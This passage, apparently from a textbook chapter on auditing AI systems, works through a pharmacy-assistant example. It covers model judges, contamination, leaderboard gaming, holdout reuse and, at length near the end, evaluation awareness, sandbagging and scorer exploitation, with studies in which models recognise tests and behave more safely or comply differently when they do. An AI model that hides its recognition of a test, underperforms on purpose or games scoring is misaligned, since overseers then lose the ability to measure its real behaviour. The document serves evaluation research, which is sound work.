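The auditor has to estimate ρ from a pilot, and an estimate that is too high makes the result less precise than planned. Suppose the auditor plans for a correlation of 0.8 and buys 148 expert labels, but the true correlation is 0.5. The result is as precise as 196 expert labels alone would give, less than half of the 400 intended. An estimate from one question may not hold for another. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects.

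Noise in the expert labels also limits the saving. If one physician's verdicts have a reliability of 0.64, no cheap score can have a correlation above 0.8 with them, and at least 36% of the expert work would remain even if the judge were always right. Panel verdicts are more reliable but cost more per label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which analyses the cost of human and model-assisted checking on multiple-choice tests, acknowledges that it doesn't fully model noise in expert labels.

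### Why high agreement can save so little

The pharmacy judge's verdicts match the physicians' on 97.8% of answers, but the correlation between them is only 0.50. A judge that never flagged anything would match the physicians on 98.8% of answers and save no expert work.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass-or-fail scores, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of randomly sampled expert labels needed by more than half. This is a problem for auditors of new models, which may be better than any available judge. When a model gives a correct answer that the judge would have got wrong, the judge marks it as a mistake. If every tested model correctly answers every question the judge does, and more, the judge ranks the models in reverse order.

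This limit usually applies to claims about rare failures too. The assistant gives dangerous answers 1.2% of the time, and the pharmacy judge would have to make mistakes less often than that to avoid the limit, but it makes them on 2.2% of answers.

### Savings in practice

In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Dorner and colleagues rarely found that a model judge could replace more than half of the expert labels. A judge could do so only when it was one of the best models of the time and was judging much weaker ones.

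Savings in machine translation were smaller still. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used six datasets in which people had already scored the output of 11 to 17 translation systems. It calculated how many human labels each automatic metric would save in a comparison of two systems. The best metric would have saved 15.5% of the labels for English to German, 13.5% for English to Russian, 12.4% for Czech to Ukrainian and 10.1% for Japanese to English.

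Those metrics look much better by the usual standard, which is the correlation between a metric's average score for each system and the average human score. For Czech to Ukrainian, one metric had a correlation of 0.98 but would have saved only 11% of the labels. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels most of the metric's mistakes, but the saving depends on whether the metric correctly predicts which system did better on each sentence. On that dataset, the typical metric had a correlation of 0.43 with human scores for one system's sentences, but only 0.25 for the differences in score between two systems. An auditor comparing two versions of the pharmacy assistant should therefore run the pilot on the differences between their scores.

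Chatbot comparisons suggest a similar figure. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and its choices matched human preferences 68.34% of the time. If each side wins half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions, the correlation between its choices and human preferences is 0.37, so the judge could replace at most 13% of the human labels.

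These savings are modest, but using the cheap score alone can produce misleading confidence intervals. When Gao and colleagues used only scores from the language-model judge GEMBA, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Adding human labels brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human labels alone.

Very small expert samples can also make results unreliable, because the auditor has to estimate both λ and the margin of error from them. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 labels, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of up to 12.3%. A permutation test, which repeats the calculation after randomly reversing the signs of the differences, stayed close to 5%.

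### Screening every answer and confirming the flagged ones

If the pharmacy chain wants to find dangerous answers so that it can fix their causes, its physicians will find far more in the same time by reading the answers the judge flags than by reading a random sample, since 500 random answers contain only about six dangerous ones. How many of the flagged answers are dangerous depends on the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of dangerous answers it flags, here 80%), its *specificity* (the share of safe answers it passes, 98%) and the *prevalence* of dangerous answers (1.2%).

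| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 198 | 294 |
| Passed | 24 | 9,682 | 9,706 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Judging all 10,000 answers costs $1,000, and having physicians read the 294 flagged ones costs $58,800. The physicians confirm 96 failures, at a combined cost of about $620 each. Having them read all 10,000 answers would cost $2 million. The cost per confirmed failure rises as failures get rarer, because false alarms make up more of the flagged answers. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only 1 flagged answer in 26 would be dangerous, and each confirmed failure would cost over $5,000 in physicians' fees alone.

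The physicians will not find the 24 dangerous answers that the judge passed, however carefully they read the answers it flagged. An auditor who reported the 96 confirmed cases as the total would calculate a failure rate of 0.96% and wrongly support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100.

The physicians also have to read a random sample of passed answers to estimate how many dangerous ones the screen misses. If they read 300, they would find nothing dangerous 48% of the time. In that case, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1% of the passed group, or about 97 missed answers. The failure rate for the whole log could then be anywhere from 0.96% to about 1.9%, so the claim remains unproven. Finding nothing dangerous in a sample of 1,000 would lower the bound to about 29 missed answers, but reading that many would cost $200,000.

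Making the judge stricter is a cheaper way to find the missed cases. Suppose a lower threshold for flagging raises the judge's sensitivity to 95% but also raises the share of safe answers it flags to 10%. The physicians then read 1,102 answers and confirm 114 failures, so the 18 extra failures cost about $9,000 each, compared with about $81,000 each if the physicians read passed answers at random. The auditor still needs some random checks, because it can't tell from the confirmed cases alone how many failures remain.

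The physicians' verdicts are also better evidence if the physicians can't see the judge's ratings, which the student testers with AI help could see. The auditor can hide the ratings by mixing flagged and passed answers together and removing the labels.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A benchmark could also stand in for an uplift trial, which is too slow and expensive to run for every new model. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", similar to the easily measured immune responses that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. During a trial, researchers would record in detail how participants used the AI, then match their failures and successes to benchmark tasks about the same laboratory methods. If one model had led participants into a common mistake and another hadn't, the researchers would check whether the benchmark showed the same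 difference. Once they had established such links, they could use the benchmark to estimate uplift for later models before release, at roughly a tenth of the cost of a trial or less.

The reanalysis of the novice laboratory trial by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans suggests one such task, which is recommending the right pieces of DNA. A benchmark can test directly whether a model does this.

However, the proposal lacks the random sample that makes it safe to correct a cheap score. When physicians label randomly chosen answers from the assistant, they check the judge on the same kind of answer the auditor wants to know about. A trial of older models checks the benchmark only on those models, and a new model isn't a random draw from them.

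Medical researchers face the same difficulty with *surrogate endpoints*, quick measurements that stand in for slower outcomes such as death. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, so cholesterol looked like a good surrogate for drugs against heart disease. Torcetrapib, a later drug that worked by a different mechanism, lowered LDL cholesterol and greatly raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. But Pfizer stopped a trial of about 15,000 patients in 2006 because more people were dying with the drug than without it. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol tests can't detect. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice had set out a strict condition that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

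A benchmark that predicted uplift well for older AI models may overestimate or underestimate it for a new one. Suppose a benchmark on choosing pieces of DNA had predicted uplift well for the models of 2025. Once models gave reliable advice on this, higher scores might bring little extra uplift, because novices would still fail for lack of hands-on skill. Or a new model might watch a novice's work on video and correct their technique. Uplift would then rise while the benchmark score stayed the same, and the auditor would miss it. By SecureBio's reasoning, missing a rise is the worse mistake, because ruling out a real danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm. SecureBio also says that the connection between scores and potential harm is poorly understood, and that real-world effects may jump when a model crosses some threshold.

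Training can also change a model's benchmark score without changing the ability it measures, for instance if the benchmark's answers leak into the training data. In *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, Fu and Green (2025) require that an experiment's treatment not affect the errors in measuring its outcome. For benchmarks, the treatment is a new round of training, and leaked answers violate this condition.

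Testing whether changes in scores track changes in uplift would take many trials, because each trial adds only one comparison between the two. At METR's suggested pace of two trials a year, it would take three years to run six. They would cost about $11 million if each cost as much as the novice trial. If those six trials showed a correlation of 0.8 between scores and uplift, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.98. The real uncertainty would be greater, because each trial's estimate of uplift could be as imprecise as the novice trial's.

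For now, benchmark scores are better for deciding which models need a trial than for replacing one. An auditor who uses them as a screen should also run an occasional trial on a model whose scores haven't risen, just as physicians read some of the answers the judge passed. If uplift is higher than the scores predicted, the benchmark needs new tasks before anyone relies on it again.

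## Tests that lose value with use

An auditor may need to replace even sound questions, because developers learn from every test they can see. Suppose the pharmacy chain's auditor publishes 500 questions and runs them every quarter. The assistant's score could then rise in three ways without the assistant becoming safer. The questions could enter its training data. Its developer could build ten versions and submit the one that happened to score best. Or the assistant could learn in training to do whatever earns points under the scoring guide, such as adding "see a doctor" to every answer, instead of learning to give safe advice.

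A fixed public test is usually preferable because it is the most repeatable kind and anyone can check it. But the developer also knows exactly what the auditor will ask and can practise as often as it likes. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that a widely watched open benchmark invites heavy iteration on prompts and settings. Such a test can lose validity while remaining just as reliable. A physician's unscripted conversations are hard to prepare for, although they are also hard to repeat.

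### Questions in the training data

*Contamination* means that test items have entered a model's training data. If the assistant has learned safe answers to a share *c* of the questions, and its true failure rate is *p*, the auditor will observe a rate of about

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-c)\,p$$

An assistant that gives dangerous answers 3% of the time would show a rate of 0.9% if it had learned safe answers to 70% of the test questions. That result would seem to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are dangerous.

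*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls contamination of published items nearly inevitable, because developers try to train on almost all available text. Private items are safer but can leak during testing, because the auditor has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs there. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed published research to find out how much test data researchers had sent to closed models in ways that let developers train on it. An auditor can use a contract to forbid the developer from storing the questions, or run the model on separate machines if the developer agrees.

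New questions don't always expose contamination. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English-French models, describes one that was deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. It didn't reach perfect scores on them, so an imperfect score doesn't prove that a model is clean. On benchmarks left out of the training mix, the model did no worse than before, and on one of them, CareQA, it gained as much as 17 points. It may have learned related facts or the style of such questions. An auditor who expected a contaminated model to do badly on new questions would have cleared this one.

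### Picking the version that scores best

Selection can inflate a score even if nobody has seen the questions. Suppose a developer submits *K* versions of equal true quality μ, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The expected best score is

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + c_K\,\sigma$$

where *c_K* is the average largest value among *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 2 points, the inflation is as follows.

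| Versions submitted | *c_K* | Expected inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

If the versions differ in true quality, part of the top scorer's lead is real. For example, if true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten versions would score about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. Testing every version on the same questions also reduces the inflation from picking the top score, because an unusually easy set of questions raises every version's score.

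Selection does more damage when the audit has a pass mark. If passing requires no failures in 299 prompts, a version that fails on 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing. A developer with ten such versions, whose failures are unrelated, has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The auditor can remove the bias by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and ignoring its earlier score.

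*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. The site let some companies test private versions of their models without publishing the results. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

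To test how much a second submission could help, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company that could hide the lower score would benefit from it. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest score from 27 identical submissions would be about 22 points too high on average.

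A simulation in the paper suggests that companies gain more than this, partly because the simulated versions differ in true quality. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the site, and they disclose this.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. An auditor can put both conditions in a contract at almost no cost. If the standard error is 2 points, allowing three versions instead of ten cuts the inflation from 3.1 points to 1.7.

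### Averaging over judges and wordings

Auditors can also reduce the noise in scores, which developers benefit from when they report only the best of several versions. Messing used 4,676 Arena comparisons to calculate how much a developer could gain by submitting 27 versions and reporting the best. The gains are in Elo points, the unit of Arena scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. The last column projects the gains for 3,464 votes per model, the median number when a model joined the live leaderboard.

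| Who decides the comparisons | Gain in this sample | Projected gain with more votes |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge with one set of instructions | 56 | 41 |
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| Three AI judges with five sets of instructions each | 32 | 7 |

Averaging scores over all 15 combinations of three judges and five sets of instructions cut the range open to gaming by 43%, from 56 points to 32. Using three judges with one set of instructions, or one judge with five sets, cut it only to 46 points.

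The 43% figure applies to AI-judged tests of this size and isn't a correction to the live Arena, which relies on human votes. The advantage of averaging grows with more votes per model, because extra comparisons don't remove a single judge's quirks. But averaging requires 15 verdicts on each comparison instead of one.

### Training for the score

Averaging doesn't stop a developer from training a model to score well with all three judges. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such training by raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Part of that gain may be real skill at what Arena visitors ask for, but it's poor evidence of general ability.

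New questions offer little protection here. If the pharmacy assistant has learned that answers ending in "see a doctor" get higher scores from the judge, it will also use the phrase on new questions. The auditor needs a different measure of the same property, such as physicians' verdicts on a random sample of answers. If the judge flags fewer dangerous answers each quarter but the physicians don't, the assistant has probably learned how to get good scores from the judge.

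Tests can lose value without developers intending it. Stanford University's *Ecosystem*, a draft textbook chapter, distinguishes contamination, repeated querying, selective submission and training for a ranking, because each needs a different defence. For repeated querying, it proposes limiting what developers learn from their scores.

### Revealing less about each score

A developer who never sees the correct answers can still use scores to infer some of them. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions. A developer submits random answers 100 times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so by a rough calculation the combined submission would score about 60%. It would score about 50% on new questions, because it is built from random guesses.

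*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a *reusable holdout* designed to prevent this. A holdout is a set of examples kept apart from training. In an audit, the developer would have practice questions and the auditor would keep hidden ones of the same kind. For each version the developer submits, the auditor's software compares that version's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with some random noise added, the software returns the practice score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with a little noise and counts this toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the software answers no more queries.

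The developer therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden questions except when its practice score is misleading. In an experiment with random data, where no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy, reusing a holdout in the ordinary way gave a reported accuracy of over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true figure.

The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden questions, as long as few of them use up the budget. To keep all *m* answers within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, given a budget of *B* misleading practice scores, the constants in the proof give

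$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, an accuracy of 5 points and 95% confidence, the proof's guarantee requires about 69 million hidden questions. No auditor can write that many questions about medicines, though a million queries would need only about 1.6 times as many. Dwork and colleagues say that they don't intend the values in the proof for direct use. Their experiment worked with 10,000 hidden examples and less noise than the proof requires, but without the guarantee. An auditor with 500 questions can use the procedure, but the guarantee won't apply.

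An auditor who needs to report only the best result so far can use a simpler method. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed it in *The Ladder* for competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants submit answers many times. The software releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

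The Ladder sets no limit on the number of submissions. For *k* submissions and *n* hidden examples, its worst-case error grows no faster than the first expression below, while the error under Kaggle's ordinary method can grow as fast as the second:

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the second expression by 10 and the first by less than 1.5. However, the participant gets no score for a version that isn't clearly better. Halving the guaranteed worst-case error also takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for the error of a single ordinary score.

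When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed. That competition had shown little overfitting (scores inflated by tuning to the hidden data), so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it protects against dishonest participants comes from Blum and Hardt's simulation of the random-answer attack. Participants can weaken this protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor should therefore treat all of a company's teams as one participant.

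Both methods protect the scores, but neither prevents contamination, because anyone who can read a question about paracetamol can look up the answer. They suit the months when a developer is still improving the assistant. For the final audit, the auditor can keep a separate set of questions that nobody has used for feedback.

### The price of renewing the questions

Suppose the auditor tests the pharmacy assistant every quarter for three years, with 500 questions each time, and that it costs $50 to write a question and have a pharmacist check it. The auditor could reuse one private set or write a new set for every audit. It could also rotate four sets, each with 400 questions of its own and 100 that all four share, or draw 500 questions at random each time from a bank of 5,000.

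| Design | Questions to write | Cost | Already used, 4th audit | Already used, 12th audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private set | 500 | $25,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Four rotating sets | 1,700 | $85,000 | 20% | 100% |
| Random draws from a bank | 5,000 | $250,000 | 27% | 69% |
| New questions every time | 6,000 | $300,000 | 0% | 0% |

The private set is cheap and works well once. Rotation protects the first year's audits for about a third of the price of a bank, but from the fifth audit on, the developer has already seen every question. The bank protects less than its size suggests, because by the twelfth audit a developer that had stored and trained on every earlier question could make a true failure rate of 3% look like 0.9%. Still, the developer can't tell which questions will come up, and preparing for 5,000 varied questions is closer to learning the subject than preparing for 500.

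A bank also needs *calibration*, measuring each question's difficulty so that the auditor can adjust for an easy or hard draw. Having ten other models answer all 5,000 questions, at $0.10 an answer, adds $5,000. If companies host those models, they receive the whole bank before the first audit. The auditor can avoid this by running open models on its own machines.

New questions make it harder to compare results over time, because the auditor can no longer compare two versions' answers to the same questions. If two versions each score near 80% on 500 questions, and their scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, switching to separate random sets raises the standard error of the difference from 1.8 percentage points to 2.5. If this year's pharmacists also write harder questions than last year's, a better assistant may score lower, and the auditor can't find out why by adding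 more of the new questions.

The 100 questions shared by the rotating sets help auditors tell a change in the assistant from a change in the test. They are also the most exposed, because the developer receives them every quarter. If the assistant's score rises much more on these questions than on the others, that suggests a leak.

Running the old model version on the new questions is the cheapest way to link old and new results, at about $50 for 500 automated answers, but it is possible only if the old version still exists. Benchmark maintainers don't always run older models on new questions. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes results for 72 models on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that gains new problems over time. Newer models were tested on all 1,055 problems, but older ones were tested on only 713 or 880. Comparing their overall scores therefore mixes progress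 in the models with changes in the problems.

Tests that cost far more per item may be too expensive to renew. An auditor can't replace a $2.9 million biology benchmark every quarter, so its items have to stay secret for longer.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

When test questions are kept private, outsiders lose their best way to find mistakes in them, and expert review misses many of them. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes several levels between full publication and full secrecy. For example, a benchmark's owner can publish the questions without the answers, or share everything with researchers on request.

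*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps its live questions, target meanings and scoring anchors private but publishes its method, results and some examples. Its creators also compared their AI judges with professional annotators. Another team could build a similar test, but nobody outside the project can rerun the original questions to check a particular score, so readers have to trust the people who wrote them. The creators consider this the right trade-off for a benchmark meant to last.

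That trust may be misplaced if the test's owner depends on the companies it grades. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that private evaluators may have business relationships with leading developers. It also argues that when a company supplies both training data and tests, its annotators' tastes will favour models trained on that data. The paper does not measure how often these problems occur. Stanford University lists conflicts of interest and selective disclosure by evaluators as open problems that call for rules on who may run a benchmark and what they must reveal.

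The benefit of keeping test questions secret is also poorly measured. The Stanford chapter cites a 2024 re-test with new grade-school arithmetic questions as clean evidence of contamination in public benchmarks. A literature search found no comparable study that measures the gap between public and private scores for 2026 models, so an auditor can't look up how many points to subtract from a public score.

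*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing questions in a form that researchers can use for testing but models can't learn from. This is an idea for the field to pursue, and auditors can't yet rely on it.

An auditor who writes new questions for every audit needs to keep them secret only until the test is over. Before testing, the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Afterwards, the auditor can release the questions, answers and scoring guide so that outsiders can check the questions against the fingerprint and look for errors. Once released, those questions can't be reused in later audits. An auditor who reuses a private question set or question bank can instead give the questions to a second auditor with no ties to the developer, who reruns a sample and reports whether the scores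 agree.

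## Systems that recognise or exploit a test

Writing new questions for every audit stops a developer from training a system on them, but the system can still change its behaviour during the test. If the pharmacy assistant receives 500 tidy questions about medicines in a row, and none about an order or opening hours, it may infer that it is being tested.

An auditor needs to keep four things apart here:

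- *Evaluation awareness* is a system's recognition that someone is testing it.
- *Behaving differently because of it* could mean referring more questions to a pharmacist than the assistant would with a real customer.
- *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, such as feigning ignorance of how pharmacists check prescriptions.
- *Exploiting the scorer* means earning marks without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key on the test server.

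Recognising a test, deliberately underperforming on it and exploiting its scoring each need separate evidence. A system can recognise a test and still answer as usual, and a low score may reflect a real lack of ability. A system can also exploit a scorer without showing any sign that it recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that exploit flaws in how tasks are scored and found that they very rarely mentioned being tested, though it adds that they may sometimes know and not show it. Recognition and exploitation can also occur together, if a system realises it is being tested and looks for the answers.

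### How recognition distorts a failure rate

Suppose the system recognises a share *r* of the test questions. It fails on a share *p*ᴿ of the questions it recognises and a share *p*ᵁ of the others. The test then measures a mixture of the two rates:

$$p_{\text{test}} = r\,p_R + (1-r)\,p_U$$

If the pharmacy assistant gives dangerous answers to 5% of customers' questions, but recognises 80% of test questions and answers all of those safely, the auditor should expect a test failure rate of 0.2 × 5% = 1%. The table shows the effect of making the test ten times larger.

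| Questions | Dangerous answers | 95% interval | Includes the true 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | No |

The larger test is more repeatable, but it leads to a worse conclusion. The interval from 100 questions is wide enough to include the rate customers will experience, whereas testing with 1,000 gives the auditor a precise estimate of a different rate.

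Test recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean run. An auditor who sees no failures in 299 questions can normally rule out failure rates above 1%. If the system recognises 80% of the questions as tests, the auditor can rule out only rates above 5%, because just one question in five provides information about ordinary behaviour.

If an auditor knew the share of tests the assistant recognised, *r*, and the assistant never failed those tests, the auditor could correct the measured failure rate by dividing it by 1 − *r*. But the corrected rate depends heavily on *r*. A measured rate of 1% implies a true rate of 2% if the assistant recognises 50% of tests, 5% if it recognises 80%, and 10% if it recognises 90%.

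Systems also mistake real users for testers. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, examined the reasoning that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, writes before it answers. In 9.5% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, this reasoning mentioned an intent to evaluate the model. If *s* is the share of real conversations that the system takes for tests, the difference between use and test is

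$$p_{\text{use}} - p_{\text{test}} = (r-s)(p_U-p_R)$$

The bias disappears if the system suspects a test as often with customers as with auditors, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. A test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, if the system behaves worse because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

### When more questions add nothing

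The mixture model treats each question separately, so a larger test still includes some questions that the system does not recognise as a test. This might not hold in a case Kaur considers, where the system infers once that it is under test and adopts a single strategy for everything that follows. The auditor can then learn about the system's safety only through that strategy, and further questions only show more precisely what the strategy is. Kaur's argument rests on the data processing inequality. Under this theorem of information theory, when information passes through a chain of steps, no later step can contain more of it than an earlier one did. The strategy therefore limits what the auditor can learn, however many tests are combined.

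A simple example shows how low the limit can be. Suppose an acceptable system always passes, and a faulty one has a chance *w* of recognising the audit and behaving well throughout. Otherwise it fails on a share *p* of the questions. A clean run of *n* questions multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by

$$\Lambda_0 = w + (1-w)(1-p)^n$$

As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero and the ratio approaches *w*. However many clean answers the system gives, the odds can fall by at most half if *w* is 50%, or tenfold if *w* is 10%. The regulator from the section on claims, who wanted a hundredfold reduction, could get it from such a test only if *w* were at most 1%.

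Kaur's argument is conditional. It doesn't show that current systems adopt one strategy for a whole audit, and Kaur leaves open how far adaptive testing could help with rare harms. But the argument gives the auditor a reason to spend part of the budget on evidence that doesn't depend on how the system behaves in a test it can recognise.

### Measuring recognition

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They report the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model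 in each company's family did best.

These scores show what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted, so an auditor can't use 0.89 as the value of *r*. Li and colleagues also chose the wording that worked best for each model, which suits measuring an ability but makes the conditions unlike an ordinary test. They did not measure whether the models' behaviour changed.

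Open models do less well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 beat chance and that the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Some of the models' success came from reacting to the format of the prompts. On prompts whose format no longer gave away their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. That model had apparently learned what a benchmark question looks like, which is of little use for spotting a well-disguised test.

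Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over training. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which company's models are more aware of being tested.

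A low rate of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute compared two Anthropic models in both ways, and Donnelly and colleagues report these results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An auditor who only read the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by about four-fifths, even though the model's ability to identify a test had more than tripled. Asking the model afterwards may also prompt a suspicion it didn't have while working.

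Another method is to look for recognition in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a *probe*, a simple statistical rule that reads a property from this activity. In all six open models they studied, the best version of the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's readings and whether the model mentioned a test was below 0.19 for every model, close to what a random rule achieved. The researchers' AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses.

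Anthropic's findings on whether its recent models recognise tests are mixed. It reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" for Claude Opus 4.8, and said in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, found no new concerning alignment properties, but that finding covers the model's conduct as a whole and does not show whether test recognition rose or fell.

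### Whether recognition changes behaviour

When a model mentions being tested and also behaves well, recognising the test may not be the reason for the good behaviour. The most obvious test questions may also be the easiest to refuse. Experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested, while keeping the task the same, provide better evidence.

Apollo Research and OpenAI inserted or removed passages about being tested in a model's reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed, as Donnelly and colleagues describe. Anthropic instead suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. This made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

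The effect was smaller in a later model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help real users with misuse than its test results suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, it would also do this with real users, and the experiment removed a useful habit.

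Nayan and colleagues used a cheaper method, which was to tell the model what kind of situation it was in. They gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests under different descriptions:

| What the prompt added | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

The models were more careful when told about a grader, which fits the concern that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. But they were at least as careful when told that the situation was real, so perhaps any remark about the situation makes a model more cautious. For one model, calling the request hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons were statistically significant, so the experiment found no clear effect for most of these models.

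People disagree about how much this evidence matters. Some think that awareness of being tested undermines behavioural tests altogether. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. According to Bharadwaj's summary, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

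Other studies have found that the measured effect of recognising a test is often small. Knecht and colleagues added and removed statements about testing in the reasoning of open models, and found at most small effects on the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared how openly 15 models acknowledged a hint from the user and a hint from a tool. In their reasoning, 11 of the models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time under every condition, and excluding those cases didn't remove the difference between user and tool hints.

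Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments can change different things. Editing a model's reasoning can remove a remark about a test, but not recognition that the model never expressed. If such editing changes little, that is therefore good evidence that the remarks have little effect, but weaker evidence that awareness has little effect.

A study that treats all remarks about being tested as one kind of awareness can also miss large effects that cancel out in the average. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated remarks like "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from remarks like "the user is testing my boundaries". In Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher after the remarks about ability. Inserting such remarks into other responses shifted compliance in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases.

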